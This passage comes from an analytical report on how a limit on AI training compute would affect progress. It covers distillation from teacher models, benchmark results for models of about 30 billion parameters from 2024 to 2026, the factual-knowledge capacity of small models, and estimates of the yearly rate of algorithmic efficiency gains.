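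Lu and Liu found the same reversal on benchmarks. They trained 24 teachers, then used each one to train a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher raised the student's average score by 4.3 per cent, the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher by 3.5 per cent and the 8-billion-parameter teacher by 2.8 per cent. The average score was about 40, so the best of these teachers added less than two points, and the differences between them were smaller.

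Longer training helps a student make use of a strong teacher. Google compared a small and a large teacher for Gemma 3 and found that the small one was better for short training runs and the large one for long runs. Gemma 3 27B was trained on over 500 tokens per parameter, while Lu and Liu's student was trained on 29. A developer at a legal compute limit who went back to 20 tokens per parameter would be closer to Lu and Liu's case, so it might do better with a middling teacher than with the strongest one. But its student would be much larger than theirs, and Busbridge and colleagues found that larger students benefit from better teachers.

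### When on-policy distillation fails

On-policy distillation has a similar weakness, and a teacher's benchmark scores are a poor guide to it. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried two teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. One was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The other was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family that scored slightly higher than the first teacher. Distillation from the smaller teacher closed more than 80 per cent of the gap between it and the student, while distillation from the larger one produced no improvement.

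They then reversed the roles, making the small model trained with reinforcement learning the student. With its own earlier version as teacher, the student's scores fell back almost exactly to their old level. The same happened with the 7-billion-parameter model as teacher, even though that model scored higher than the student. Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that a teacher has to offer something the student hasn't already encountered in training. The larger model had been trained on the same data with the same recipe, and its higher scores reflected a better fit to that data.

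A teacher with abilities the student lacks can still fail to improve it if their reasoning styles differ too much, because the teacher's grades then give the student little useful feedback. Fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers beforehand largely fixed this. Using the same problems the teacher had trained on also helped, but made the student's answers less varied.

Distillation is harder for long answers. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off the student's solutions at various points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's continuation was right 37 percentage points more often than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was 2 points. The teacher's grades become less useful the further the student gets into its own solution, which is a bad sign for distilling work that takes hours and many steps.

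Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, measured how much a teacher could improve a student's solutions before any training. They had a 1.7-billion-parameter student write solutions to maths problems and replaced single tokens where a 4-billion-parameter teacher preferred a different one. The student solved 28.4 per cent of the problems alone and 74.5 per cent with about 400 replacements per solution, close to the teacher's 76.9 per cent. A single replacement in a failed solution added only 1.4 points on average.

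Small corrections therefore account for most of the teacher's advantage, but training does not reliably transfer it to the student. In the main experiment, the student came to agree with the teacher at only about 35 per cent of the places where they had differed. In several pairs of models, agreement kept rising while accuracy stalled or fell.

### Whether students pass their teachers

Student models usually score lower than a stronger teacher. Gemma 2 9B scores lower than the 27B model on all 17 benchmarks that Google reports for both. Lu and Liu's best student scored roughly 42 per cent and its teacher 43, while the student of the largest teacher scored 41 and its teacher 47.

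In some of Busbridge and colleagues' runs, however, the student predicted text better than its teacher. Lu and Liu found that a teacher with less than half the student's parameters, trained on fewer tokens, raised the student's benchmark scores by 1.3 per cent, provided most of the training signal came from the real text. In these cases the student outperforms a weak teacher mainly because it could have done so without the teacher's help, and the teacher improves it slightly.

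Phi-4 is a more useful exception. It outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, in science and maths, probably because Microsoft checked and filtered the training text. A student can also learn from several specialists, as DeepSeek-V4 did, and become better overall than any one of them. Song and Zheng caution, however, that merging good specialists doesn't automatically preserve all their strengths.

Some researchers are deliberately trying to train students that surpass their teachers. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes a method that compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the teacher before its reinforcement learning, and pushes the student past the teacher in the direction of the difference. This could work where that direction is right, but detecting when the student has gone too far requires a check other than the teacher, such as a known correct answer or a test of whether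 a program runs.

### A fixed stock of teachers

If a limit on training compute took effect and existing models stayed in use, developers could still train models under the limit on the outputs of those above it, but nobody could train new models above it. The evidence from Gemma and R1 suggests that the models under the limit could get much closer to the larger ones in maths, science questions and conversation. They would gain less in factual knowledge, where Gemma 3 27B was far behind Gemini, and probably less in long tasks.

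Anyone can run an open-weight teacher and read its probabilities, but the owner of a closed teacher may sell only the text it generates. That text is enough for R1-style distillation but not for Gemma's method or token-by-token grading. Comparing probabilities token by token is also simplest when teacher and student divide text into the same tokens.

Developers could prepare for a limit on training compute by storing a teacher's probabilities, which any number of students could then use. At 256 tokens per position and four bytes per token, the probabilities for Gemma 3 27B's 14 trillion training tokens would fill about 14 petabytes. That much storage is expensive but well within a large company's budget. Storing the probabilities would matter most if a law counted the teacher's compute towards the student's total, since a teacher with 100 billion active parameters would use 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP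 to process that much text, more than the student's own training.

The gains would shrink as students approached their teachers' ability, and the most capable models might be poor teachers for small students. But the best teacher in Li, Zuo and colleagues' experiment was no larger than its student. It gained its extra ability through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, and a developer under a compute limit could train such teachers too.

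## Models of about 30 billion parameters from 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 several companies have released successive models with around 30 billion parameters, a size that fits on a single high-end graphics card. The number of parameters, N, hardly changes from one ordinary model to the next, so under the estimate C ≈ 6 × N × D, pretraining compute can grow only if the developer uses more text, D. Any improvement that the extra text doesn't explain comes from better methods, better data or the use of a larger model in training.

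### More text for the same size

The table below covers models whose developers published token counts. Epoch AI collected the scores in August 2025, and its scores for Gemma differ from Google's by a point or two. Alibaba developed the Qwen models, and "A3B" marks a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters.

| Model | Release | Active parameters × tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
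|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 27 billion × 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 36 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 32.5 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 47 | 70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 27 billion × 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | 43 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 32.8 billion × 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 67 | 80 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 3.3 billion × 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10^23 | 62 | 78 |

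Qwen3-32B scored nearly twice as high on GPQA as Gemma 2 27B, which was released ten months earlier. It has only a fifth more parameters but was trained on nearly three times as many tokens, so its training took 3.4 times as much compute. All four dense models (those that use every parameter for every token) would exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP, Qwen3-32B by a factor of seven.

Two comparisons help separate the effect of compute from that of other factors. Gemma 3 27B took about a tenth more compute than Gemma 2 27B but scored 7 points higher on GPQA and 10 points higher on MMLU-Pro. Alibaba made QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, by giving Qwen2.5-32B a lot more reinforcement learning. With the same pretraining, the GPQA score rose from 47 to 59, and the score on Artificial Analysis's composite index rose from 26 to 48. Qwen3-32B, with twice the pretraining compute, scored 44 on that index.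 So better post-training could add more to a model's score than doubling its pretraining compute, at least on that index. Alibaba did not say how much compute the reinforcement learning took.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is the most relevant model for the middle ceiling of 10^24 FLOP because its pretraining fits under that limit. It trained on as much text as Qwen3-32B with a tenth of the compute, and scored 5 points lower on GPQA and 2 lower on MMLU-Pro. An updated version from July 2025 scored 71 on GPQA and 81 on MMLU-Pro, higher than Qwen3-32B's scores in April. However, its post-training used Alibaba's flagship models as teachers, so it stays within the limit only if the teachers' compute doesn't count.

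### The models of 2026

Alibaba released Qwen3.5-27B early in 2026 and followed it with Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 at the same size. It did not publish how many tokens it trained them on. The next table shows how much compute each model's pretraining would have taken if it had used 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 did. The index scores come from two versions of the Artificial Analysis index, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

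| Model | Release | Active parameters | Compute at 36 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Index, August 2026 | Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | April 2026 | 27 billion | 5.8 × 10^24 | 38 | – |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | 30 billion | 6.5 × 10^24 | 35 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 27 billion | 5.8 × 10^24 | 52 | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines) | November 2026 | 5.4 billion | 1.2 × 10^24 | – | 20 |
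| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | 3 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 | – | 25 |

Qwen3.8-27B's score on the Artificial Analysis index fell between August and November because the index changed, not because the model got worse. Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 in October, adding two tests and upgrading three others, and most of the questions are now private. The August scores seem to come from a single earlier version, because Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* both give Meta's larger Muse Spark 1.2 model a score of 57.

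Training a dense model with 27 billion parameters on 6.2 trillion tokens takes just over 10^24 FLOP. Google used more than twice as many tokens for Gemma 2, so the dense models of 2026 very probably exceed the middle ceiling. They would need about 60 trillion tokens to exceed the highest ceiling.

The index score rose by 14 points from Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.8-27B in about four months. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026), the newer model still uses the basic architecture of Qwen3.5, so most of the gain probably came from later training. However, a developer under a compute ceiling could not copy all of the methods behind the gain. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says the 27B model was distilled from Qwen3.8-Max, which has 95 billion active parameters and would pass 10^25 FLOP after training on 17.5 trillion tokens. Meta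 also distilled Muse Glimmer from a larger model.

Qwen4-35B-A3B scored five points higher than Qwen3.8-27B with about a ninth of the compute per token. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, says that no other model with under 150 billion parameters scores as high. Pretraining Qwen4-35B-A3B would pass 10^24 FLOP only after 56 trillion tokens, so the model may fit under the middle ceiling, like Google's sparse Gemma 4 model and with the same provisos about post-training and teachers.

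Older tests can no longer show such differences. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, of 83.5 per cent for Muse Glimmer, 84.2 for Qwen3.6-27B and 85.7 for Gemma 4 31B. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer, the same models scored 52, 61 and 43 per cent, so the model with the highest GPQA Diamond score came last.

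### How far one graphics card trails the frontier

At 16 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up about 60 gigabytes, which is too much for any gaming card. Users therefore round the parameters to about 4 bits each, which shrinks the model to about 18 gigabytes but lowers its quality somewhat. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes of memory, can then run it.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on this card, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent. This lag was within Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 22 months for open models of any size, so keeping a model small enough for a home computer did not obviously lengthen it. Epoch AI's warning about benchmark tuning in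 small models also applies here, so the lag in real use could be somewhat longer.

On the same test, GPQA Diamond, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84 per cent in March 2025, and Qwen3.6-27B had matched it by April 2026. The lag was 13 months or less, since another small model may have reached that score earlier. This rough comparison is weak evidence that the lag has grown, because the top models were already close to the highest possible score in 2025.

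Qwen3.8-27B was much closer to the leaders on the broader August index. It scored 52 points, compared with 47 for Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba's previous flagship. Kimi K3, which has more than 100 times as many total parameters, scored 8 points higher than Qwen3.8-27B.

Some evidence supports the warning about tuning. Muse Glimmer mostly beats Qwen3.6-27B in Meta's own tests, but Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* points out that it scores slightly lower on the independent index. Qwen4-35B-A3B beats a much larger Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, by 61.8 to 58.7 on one software engineering test, DeepSWE, but loses to it by 16.1 to 27.1 on another, FrontierCode.

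### Facts improved least

Small models have gained much less in factual knowledge than in reasoning. Gemma 3 27B, for example, was far better than Gemma 2 27B at competition maths but hardly any better on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

Thinking Machines' larger models showed the same pattern in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on the index, up from 13 for its predecessor, Inkling Small. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets a model decline to answer, the share of correct answers rose only from 32 per cent for Inkling Small to 34 per cent for Inkling 2 Small.

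The newer model nevertheless gave far fewer wrong answers, because it attempted 53 per cent of the questions instead of 77. Its hallucination rate fell from 61 to 27 per cent. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, when it does not answer correctly. A developer can evidently teach a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge without adding to that knowledge. Not every developer has done so. Artificial Analysis found that Muse Glimmer answered about as many questions correctly as its peers, but its hallucination rate was 82 per cent. Qwen3.6-27B's was 49 per cent.

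Inkling 2 Mini provides clearer evidence of why factual knowledge lags. Half of its 24 layers run three times for each token, so the model does more computation without more parameters. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a research version in which the number of passes through these layers can vary. Extra passes improved its scores on tests of reasoning and of long documents, but not on the factual knowledge tests AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified or on two tests of knowledge about images. The company concludes that knowledge depends mostly on the total number of parameters.

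### How many facts fit in a parameter

Facts take up space in a model because it can't work them out. Someone's birth date within a 200-year period has about 73,000 possible values, so storing it takes about 16 bits (log2 of 73,000). A rule of arithmetic also takes up space, but the model can use it to answer any number of questions.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge language models can store. They trained models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how many bits the facts contained, then calculated from the models' predictions how many of those bits the models had learned. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. A birth date therefore takes up at least eight parameters.

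*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. This result is compatible with the figure of 2 bits, because memorising a string is easier than linking a fact to a name and recalling it when asked. The 3.6 figure is better read as an upper limit, and 2 as the capacity for usable facts under good conditions.

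At these rates, a model with 27 billion parameters can hold between 54 and 97 billion bits, or roughly 7 to 12 gigabytes. Its training text, at 36 trillion tokens and about four bytes per token, would come to 144,000 gigabytes. Even with better training, the model can store only a tiny fraction of that text.

Current models probably don't reach these limits, so some improvement is possible at the same size. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Marking the useful text with the name of its source recovered much of the loss. Cleaner or better-labelled data could therefore help a small model remember more, and so could repeating important facts, though a developer at the compute limit would have to drop other training text to fit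 the repeats.

### Storing more without computing more

Mixture-of-experts models offer a way round the limit, because they can have many more parameters without using more of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model with 32 experts that used about 9 per cent of its parameters at a time. It stored only about 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than a dense model. DeepSeek-V3's results are consistent with this finding. The model uses about 1.4 times as much compute per token as Gemma 3 27B but has 25 times as many parameters in total. In DeepSeek's tests, it answered 24.9 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly, two and a half times Gemma's share.

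Qwen4-35B-A3B has 20.5 billion parameters in a lookup table, in addition to the 35 billion in its name. *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026) explains how the table works. When the model reaches the word "City" in "New York City", it takes the last two tokens, "York City", and the last three, "New York City". It then uses a fixed calculation to pick eight rows of the table for each group. Each row holds 128 values learned in training, so the 16 rows give the model 2,048 values of stored information about the phrase.

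Fetching these rows takes almost no arithmetic, and the table can sit in ordinary memory or on a disk instead of on the graphics card. If its entries stored facts as densely as other parameters do, the table would raise the model's capacity by nearly 60 per cent. This estimate may be too high, because many facts don't depend on a phrase of two or three tokens. DeepSeek had tested the idea earlier under the name Engram. With the same total parameters and compute as a mixture-of-experts model, its version scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. The table seems to help reasoning at least as much as knowledge, perhaps because the early layers no longer have to compute the meanings of common phrases.

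A ceiling on training compute would not restrict any of this, since it limits arithmetic and not memory. Users, however, need enough memory to run the model. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, which is too much for an ordinary home computer unless most of the parameters can stay on a disk.

### Looking facts up instead

A search tool can supply facts a small model lacks, and using one takes no training compute. On questions with short answers, it can remove nearly all of a small model's disadvantage against a larger one. GPT-4o mini trails GPT-4o by about 30 points on SimpleQA when both answer from memory. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that with web search, a version of GPT-4o mini scored 88 per cent and a version of GPT-4o scored 90 per cent.

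Thinking Machines uses the same remedy for Inkling 2 Mini. The company says the model scores higher than open models of similar size on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, two tests of finding information on the web.

SimpleQA overstates how much search helps, however, because each question has one short answer that is usually somewhere online. Professional work is harder, and being good at finding information evidently doesn't make a model good at using it. Muse Glimmer scored 75 per cent on DeepSearchQA, above Qwen3.6-27B's 71, but did much worse on GDPval-AA, which compares models' work on realistic office tasks. Its rating there was 953, against 1,141 for Qwen3.6-27B and 1,000 for the human baseline. With a gap of 188 points, evaluators should prefer Qwen's work about three times out of four.

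Search also helps only when the model uses it, and a model that guesses as readily as Muse Glimmer may give a wrong answer from memory instead of looking it up. Solving a problem can also depend on recalling something the question doesn't mention, such as a relevant theorem or an unusual side effect of a drug. A model that has never stored that fact may not search for it.

### Where these models fall short in use

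Reports from users are favourable but describe clear limits. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, calls Qwen 3.6 27B the first model on a personal computer that made sense to him as a general intelligence. It built a working Minesweeper game with hexagonal tiles from a single prompt. It also made a web page for a candle shop, which he found practical but "unremarkable" by the standards of frontier models.

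Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the sparse model released alongside it, was about three times as fast on Migdał's laptop, at 105 tokens a second compared with 32. But it put all the code for the game in one file, although he had asked for a software package. This single failure is weak evidence that the models that best fit a low limit on training compute can be less dependable than their scores suggest.

The dense models have the opposite problem. Qwen3.8-27B gets its best score by writing very long chains of reasoning, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says it sometimes seems to overthink. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page lists an average of about 29 minutes and $3.53 per task on the company's index. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) lists $0.59 per task for Inkling 2 Mini, which has the same score, and $0.15 for OpenAI's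 GPT-6 Luna, a closed model that scores 28.

Qwen4-35B-A3B is cheaper, at $0.55 a task, but its first testers also found flaws. When 智东西 asked for a three-dimensional animation of a pelican on a bicycle, the scenery had some depth, but the bird and the bicycle looked flat. 智东西 also asked it to turn a news photograph of a crowded hearing into an animated image. The model couldn't produce that type of file, so it made an animated web page that had the right people in the right places but lacked most of the detail.

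## GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b: the same training compute five years apart

GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released five years apart, took about the same amount of training compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model released in 2020, on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model released in August 2025, took about 210,000 H100-hours, or 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP if utilisation was 40 per cent. That figure could be somewhat low. Scaling down Epoch AI's estimate for gpt-oss-120b, which took ten times as many chip-hours, gives a figure closer to 5 × 10^23. Either way, both models fall between the lowest and middle ceilings.

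GPT-3 answered about 44 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25 per cent. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b answers about 85 per cent correctly.

OpenAI describes gpt-oss-20b as building on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 architectures, but it is a mixture-of-experts model with 20.9 billion parameters, of which only 3.6 billion are active for each token. With so few active parameters, 3 × 10^23 FLOP is enough to train it on about 14 trillion tokens, about 46 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter. Two years later, DeepMind worked out that about 20 tokens per parameter is a better ratio. At that ratio, the same compute would have trained a better model than GPT-3, with about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Some of the gain since 2020 therefore comes from correcting GPT-3's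 mistake of using too many parameters and too few tokens.

### From two scores to a yearly rate

Converting the two scores into an efficiency gain requires an estimate of the compute the older methods would have needed to reach 85 per cent. Epoch AI bases its estimate on the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. Dividing that figure by gpt-oss-20b's training compute gives the total gain, and the fifth root of the total is the gain per year. On this basis, the compute needed fell 2- to 5-fold each year, or 32-fold to about 3,000-fold over five years.

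GPT-4 allows a rough check. It scored about 86 per cent in 2023 and was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 70 times as much as gpt-oss-20b. A 70-fold gain in efficiency over the five years since GPT-3 works out to 2.3-fold a year. The true rate on this test is probably higher, because GPT-4 already benefited from three years of better methods and GPT-3's recipe would probably have needed even more compute to reach the same score.

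The comparison is also imperfect because GPT-3 answered immediately, whereas gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning first. That reasoning doesn't explain most of the difference in scores, since gpt-oss-20b still scores about 80 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting.

Compute spent on other models could matter more. The usual count leaves out the compute spent on teacher models and synthetic data. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that it also leaves out the reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has published little about the data behind gpt-oss-20b, so outsiders can't tell how much larger models contributed to it. By 2025 OpenAI had also trained GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and o3, and its researchers surely used what they learned from those models to build gpt-oss-20b.

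MMLU came out after GPT-3, so only gpt-oss-20b's developers could have prepared for it. Few other tests would work for this comparison, because most tests on which GPT-3 could score at all were close to saturated before GPT-5 arrived, as Epoch AI notes.

### How researchers estimate the rate more widely

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended the loss formula given earlier so that parameters and data become more productive over time:

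L = E + A/(q_N × N)^α + B/(q_D × D)^β

The two new factors, q_N and q_D, start at 1 and grow by a fixed percentage each year. If q_D has reached 2, training on a trillion tokens is as effective as training on 2 trillion was at the start. Fitting the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 showed that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. This estimate covers only pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2- to 6-fold a year from a 2024 study, but Epoch AI's update with newer data widened it to 1.5- to 64-fold.

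Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft treaty, used a more direct method in December 2025. Scher chose a score on the Artificial Analysis index, found each model that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through those models. The slope is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. Across different scores, the median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold.

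Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and placed 179 models on it. They then described each model's capability with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a training recipe, and only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models that were not distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year's rise with compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

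Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, gave a personal best guess for Epoch AI in February 2026. It was tenfold a year, including post-training, and he said it might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | MMLU, two models | – | 2- to 5-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold |
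| Scher | Index scores, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) | 2- to 200-fold, around a guess of 20 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold |
| Ho's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold |

The newest figure, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. It combines four estimates. But Tadepalli was mainly interested in the compute needed to run a model, and focused mostly on an estimate based on the prices of open models. Developers can offer a model that is cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, but this doesn't save training compute.

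### First arrival and catch-up

The disagreement is partly because these methods measure different things. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is the first in the world to reach some level of ability. The catch-up rate is how fast the compute needed to reach that level falls afterwards. The rate of first arrival is how fast better methods raise the best result anyone can get from 10^25 FLOP when no stronger model exists.

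Scher set out to measure catch-up. In the GPT-3 comparison, gpt-oss-20b is also a case of catch-up, because GPT-4 had reached the same MMLU score more than two years earlier. Ho, Denain and colleagues came closer to measuring first arrival by following the most capable models and excluding those they knew to be distilled. However, their data may still include some distilled models, because developers often don't disclose distillation.

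Catch-up is faster partly because a model that has reached a new level can be used to train others. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with a tenth of the compute, which is equivalent to the compute needed falling about 45-fold a year. But Alibaba had used its flagship models to train the smaller one.

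Knowing that something is possible also helps. For example, Epoch AI recounts that a small team of academics nearly reproduced Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, even though little information about it was public.

The first model to reach a given level of performance may also have used more training compute than it needed. Grok 4 probably used far more. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that difference came entirely from a month of progress, the compute needed would be falling by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, per year, which is implausible.

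If nobody has ever trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation helps developers match the best existing model with less compute, but according to Epoch AI it doesn't by itself let them train a more capable one with 10^25 FLOP.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

All of these rates are based on small amounts of data. Scher's lines each pass through a handful of models, and one gave a rate of 30,000-fold a year. The estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues is 5-fold a year using only the first Llama family, 4-fold using only Llama 2, and 20-fold using only Llama 3.1. They could not explain why the Llama 3.1 figure was so different.

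The estimated rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the target score, and it could vary about tenfold with that choice in Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image recognition. Early models can reach a low target with a little more compute, so better methods appear to add little, but a high target may be almost out of their reach, which makes better methods appear to explain nearly all of the improvement.

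Ho replies that different approaches all point to a fall of several-fold a year, and that this is unlikely to be a coincidence. That is a fair point, but the approaches aren't independent, because they share many of the same models and compute estimates, and Ho led two of the studies.

Developers also tune newer models for benchmarks, which inflates the apparent gain. Ho would lower the estimates only slightly for this, because some of the models' skill carries over to other tasks. The Phi results suggest a larger correction for small models. Phi-4, which used a twenty-fifth of the training compute, easily beat the 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA but not in users' votes.

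Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more technical objection to the threefold estimate. The formula gives every developer in a given year the same q_N and q_D, although some have better methods than others. A company with better methods may decide it can succeed with less data. Models trained on less data then do nearly as well as models trained on more, so data seems to matter little, and the formula attributes the improvement to the passing of time. In Whitfill's simulations, a true gain of 45 per cent a year could be estimated at 93 per cent. If the companies with the best methods also used the most data, the same gain could be estimated at 16.5 per cent.

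There is some evidence that the estimate of threefold growth a year is too high. It depends on the exponent β, which determines how quickly loss falls as data grows. β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the method fixed, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.04. Because the estimated exponential growth rate has β in its denominator, it could be nine times too high. Dividing it by nine would reduce growth from threefold to about 13 per cent a year.

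Whitfill calls this a first-pass calculation and accepts that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The original study attributed its low figure to the size of the models in its data. Ho has still called the criticism potentially devastating. It has less force against the estimate based on the Llama families, because one company trained those models with one recipe, so differences between companies can't distort the comparison. The GPT-3 comparison also uses models from a single company.

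Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that new algorithms explain most of the measured gain. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience of training language models, estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to about tenfold, or roughly 30 per cent a year. The estimate excludes the transformer itself and the corrected balance between model size and data. Byrnes attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, distillation, and engineering that makes the same operations run faster.

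Nanochat, a small open project, illustrates the argument. It trains a model about as good as GPT-2 for $73, whereas training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Helps under a FLOP ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | No |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Yes |
| Faster running on the same chips | 2.5 | No |
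| Better data | 8 | Yes |

Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations. Together they cut it 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The split is a guess, but it shows how the gain under a compute limit can be smaller than the fall in cost.

Dario Amodei's well-known 2025 guess that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year may reflect the same confusion between cost and compute. If a company's new cluster runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed and engineers raise that to 60, each training run costs a third less but uses the same number of operations.

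Readers of Byrnes's post replied that its list of algorithms was too short. One listed about 15 techniques used by DeepSeek and Moonshot that the experiments behind the post never tested. Byrnes first estimated the total gain at three- to fivefold, then raised it to tenfold after such comments. Another reader argued that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain because it lets a small model match a much larger one.

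Under a compute ceiling, it makes little difference whether a gain comes from data or algorithms, since cleaner text improves a model trained with 10^24 FLOP just as a better design does. Data written by a larger model is different, because the ceiling would stop the growth in the supply of better models to write such data.

Progress may also have sped up since the period that the threefold estimate covers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. That favours a rate above threefold, although developers were also using more compute for reinforcement learning.

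### Which rate would hold under a ceiling

If a law stopped larger training runs but left existing models in use, developers under the ceiling would at first be catching up with the older, larger models. They would know what those models could do and might be able to learn from their outputs. Progress of 10- to 20-fold a year is plausible during this period, at least on benchmarks. The period would end once the new models came close to the old ones.

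The lower estimates, of about three- to sixfold, are then a better starting point. Ho, Denain and colleagues calculate that with training compute held fixed, better methods and data would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 0.5. The frontier has risen by 0.55 units a year with growing compute, so by this estimate progress would continue at a little over half its usual speed.

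Nobody has measured either rate under a compute ceiling. All the data come from years when the largest training runs grew about fivefold annually, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers of small models could copy methods already tested in large runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that, historically, the biggest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If that remains true, a ceiling would slow software progress as well as stopping compute growth, especially if some gains depend on scale.

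A limit on training compute could also redirect developers' effort. In the LessWrong discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the paper's researchers noted that developers have had little reason to make algorithms work well with small amounts of compute. Under a limit, every developer would have that reason, and some might find ways to save compute that nobody had looked for.

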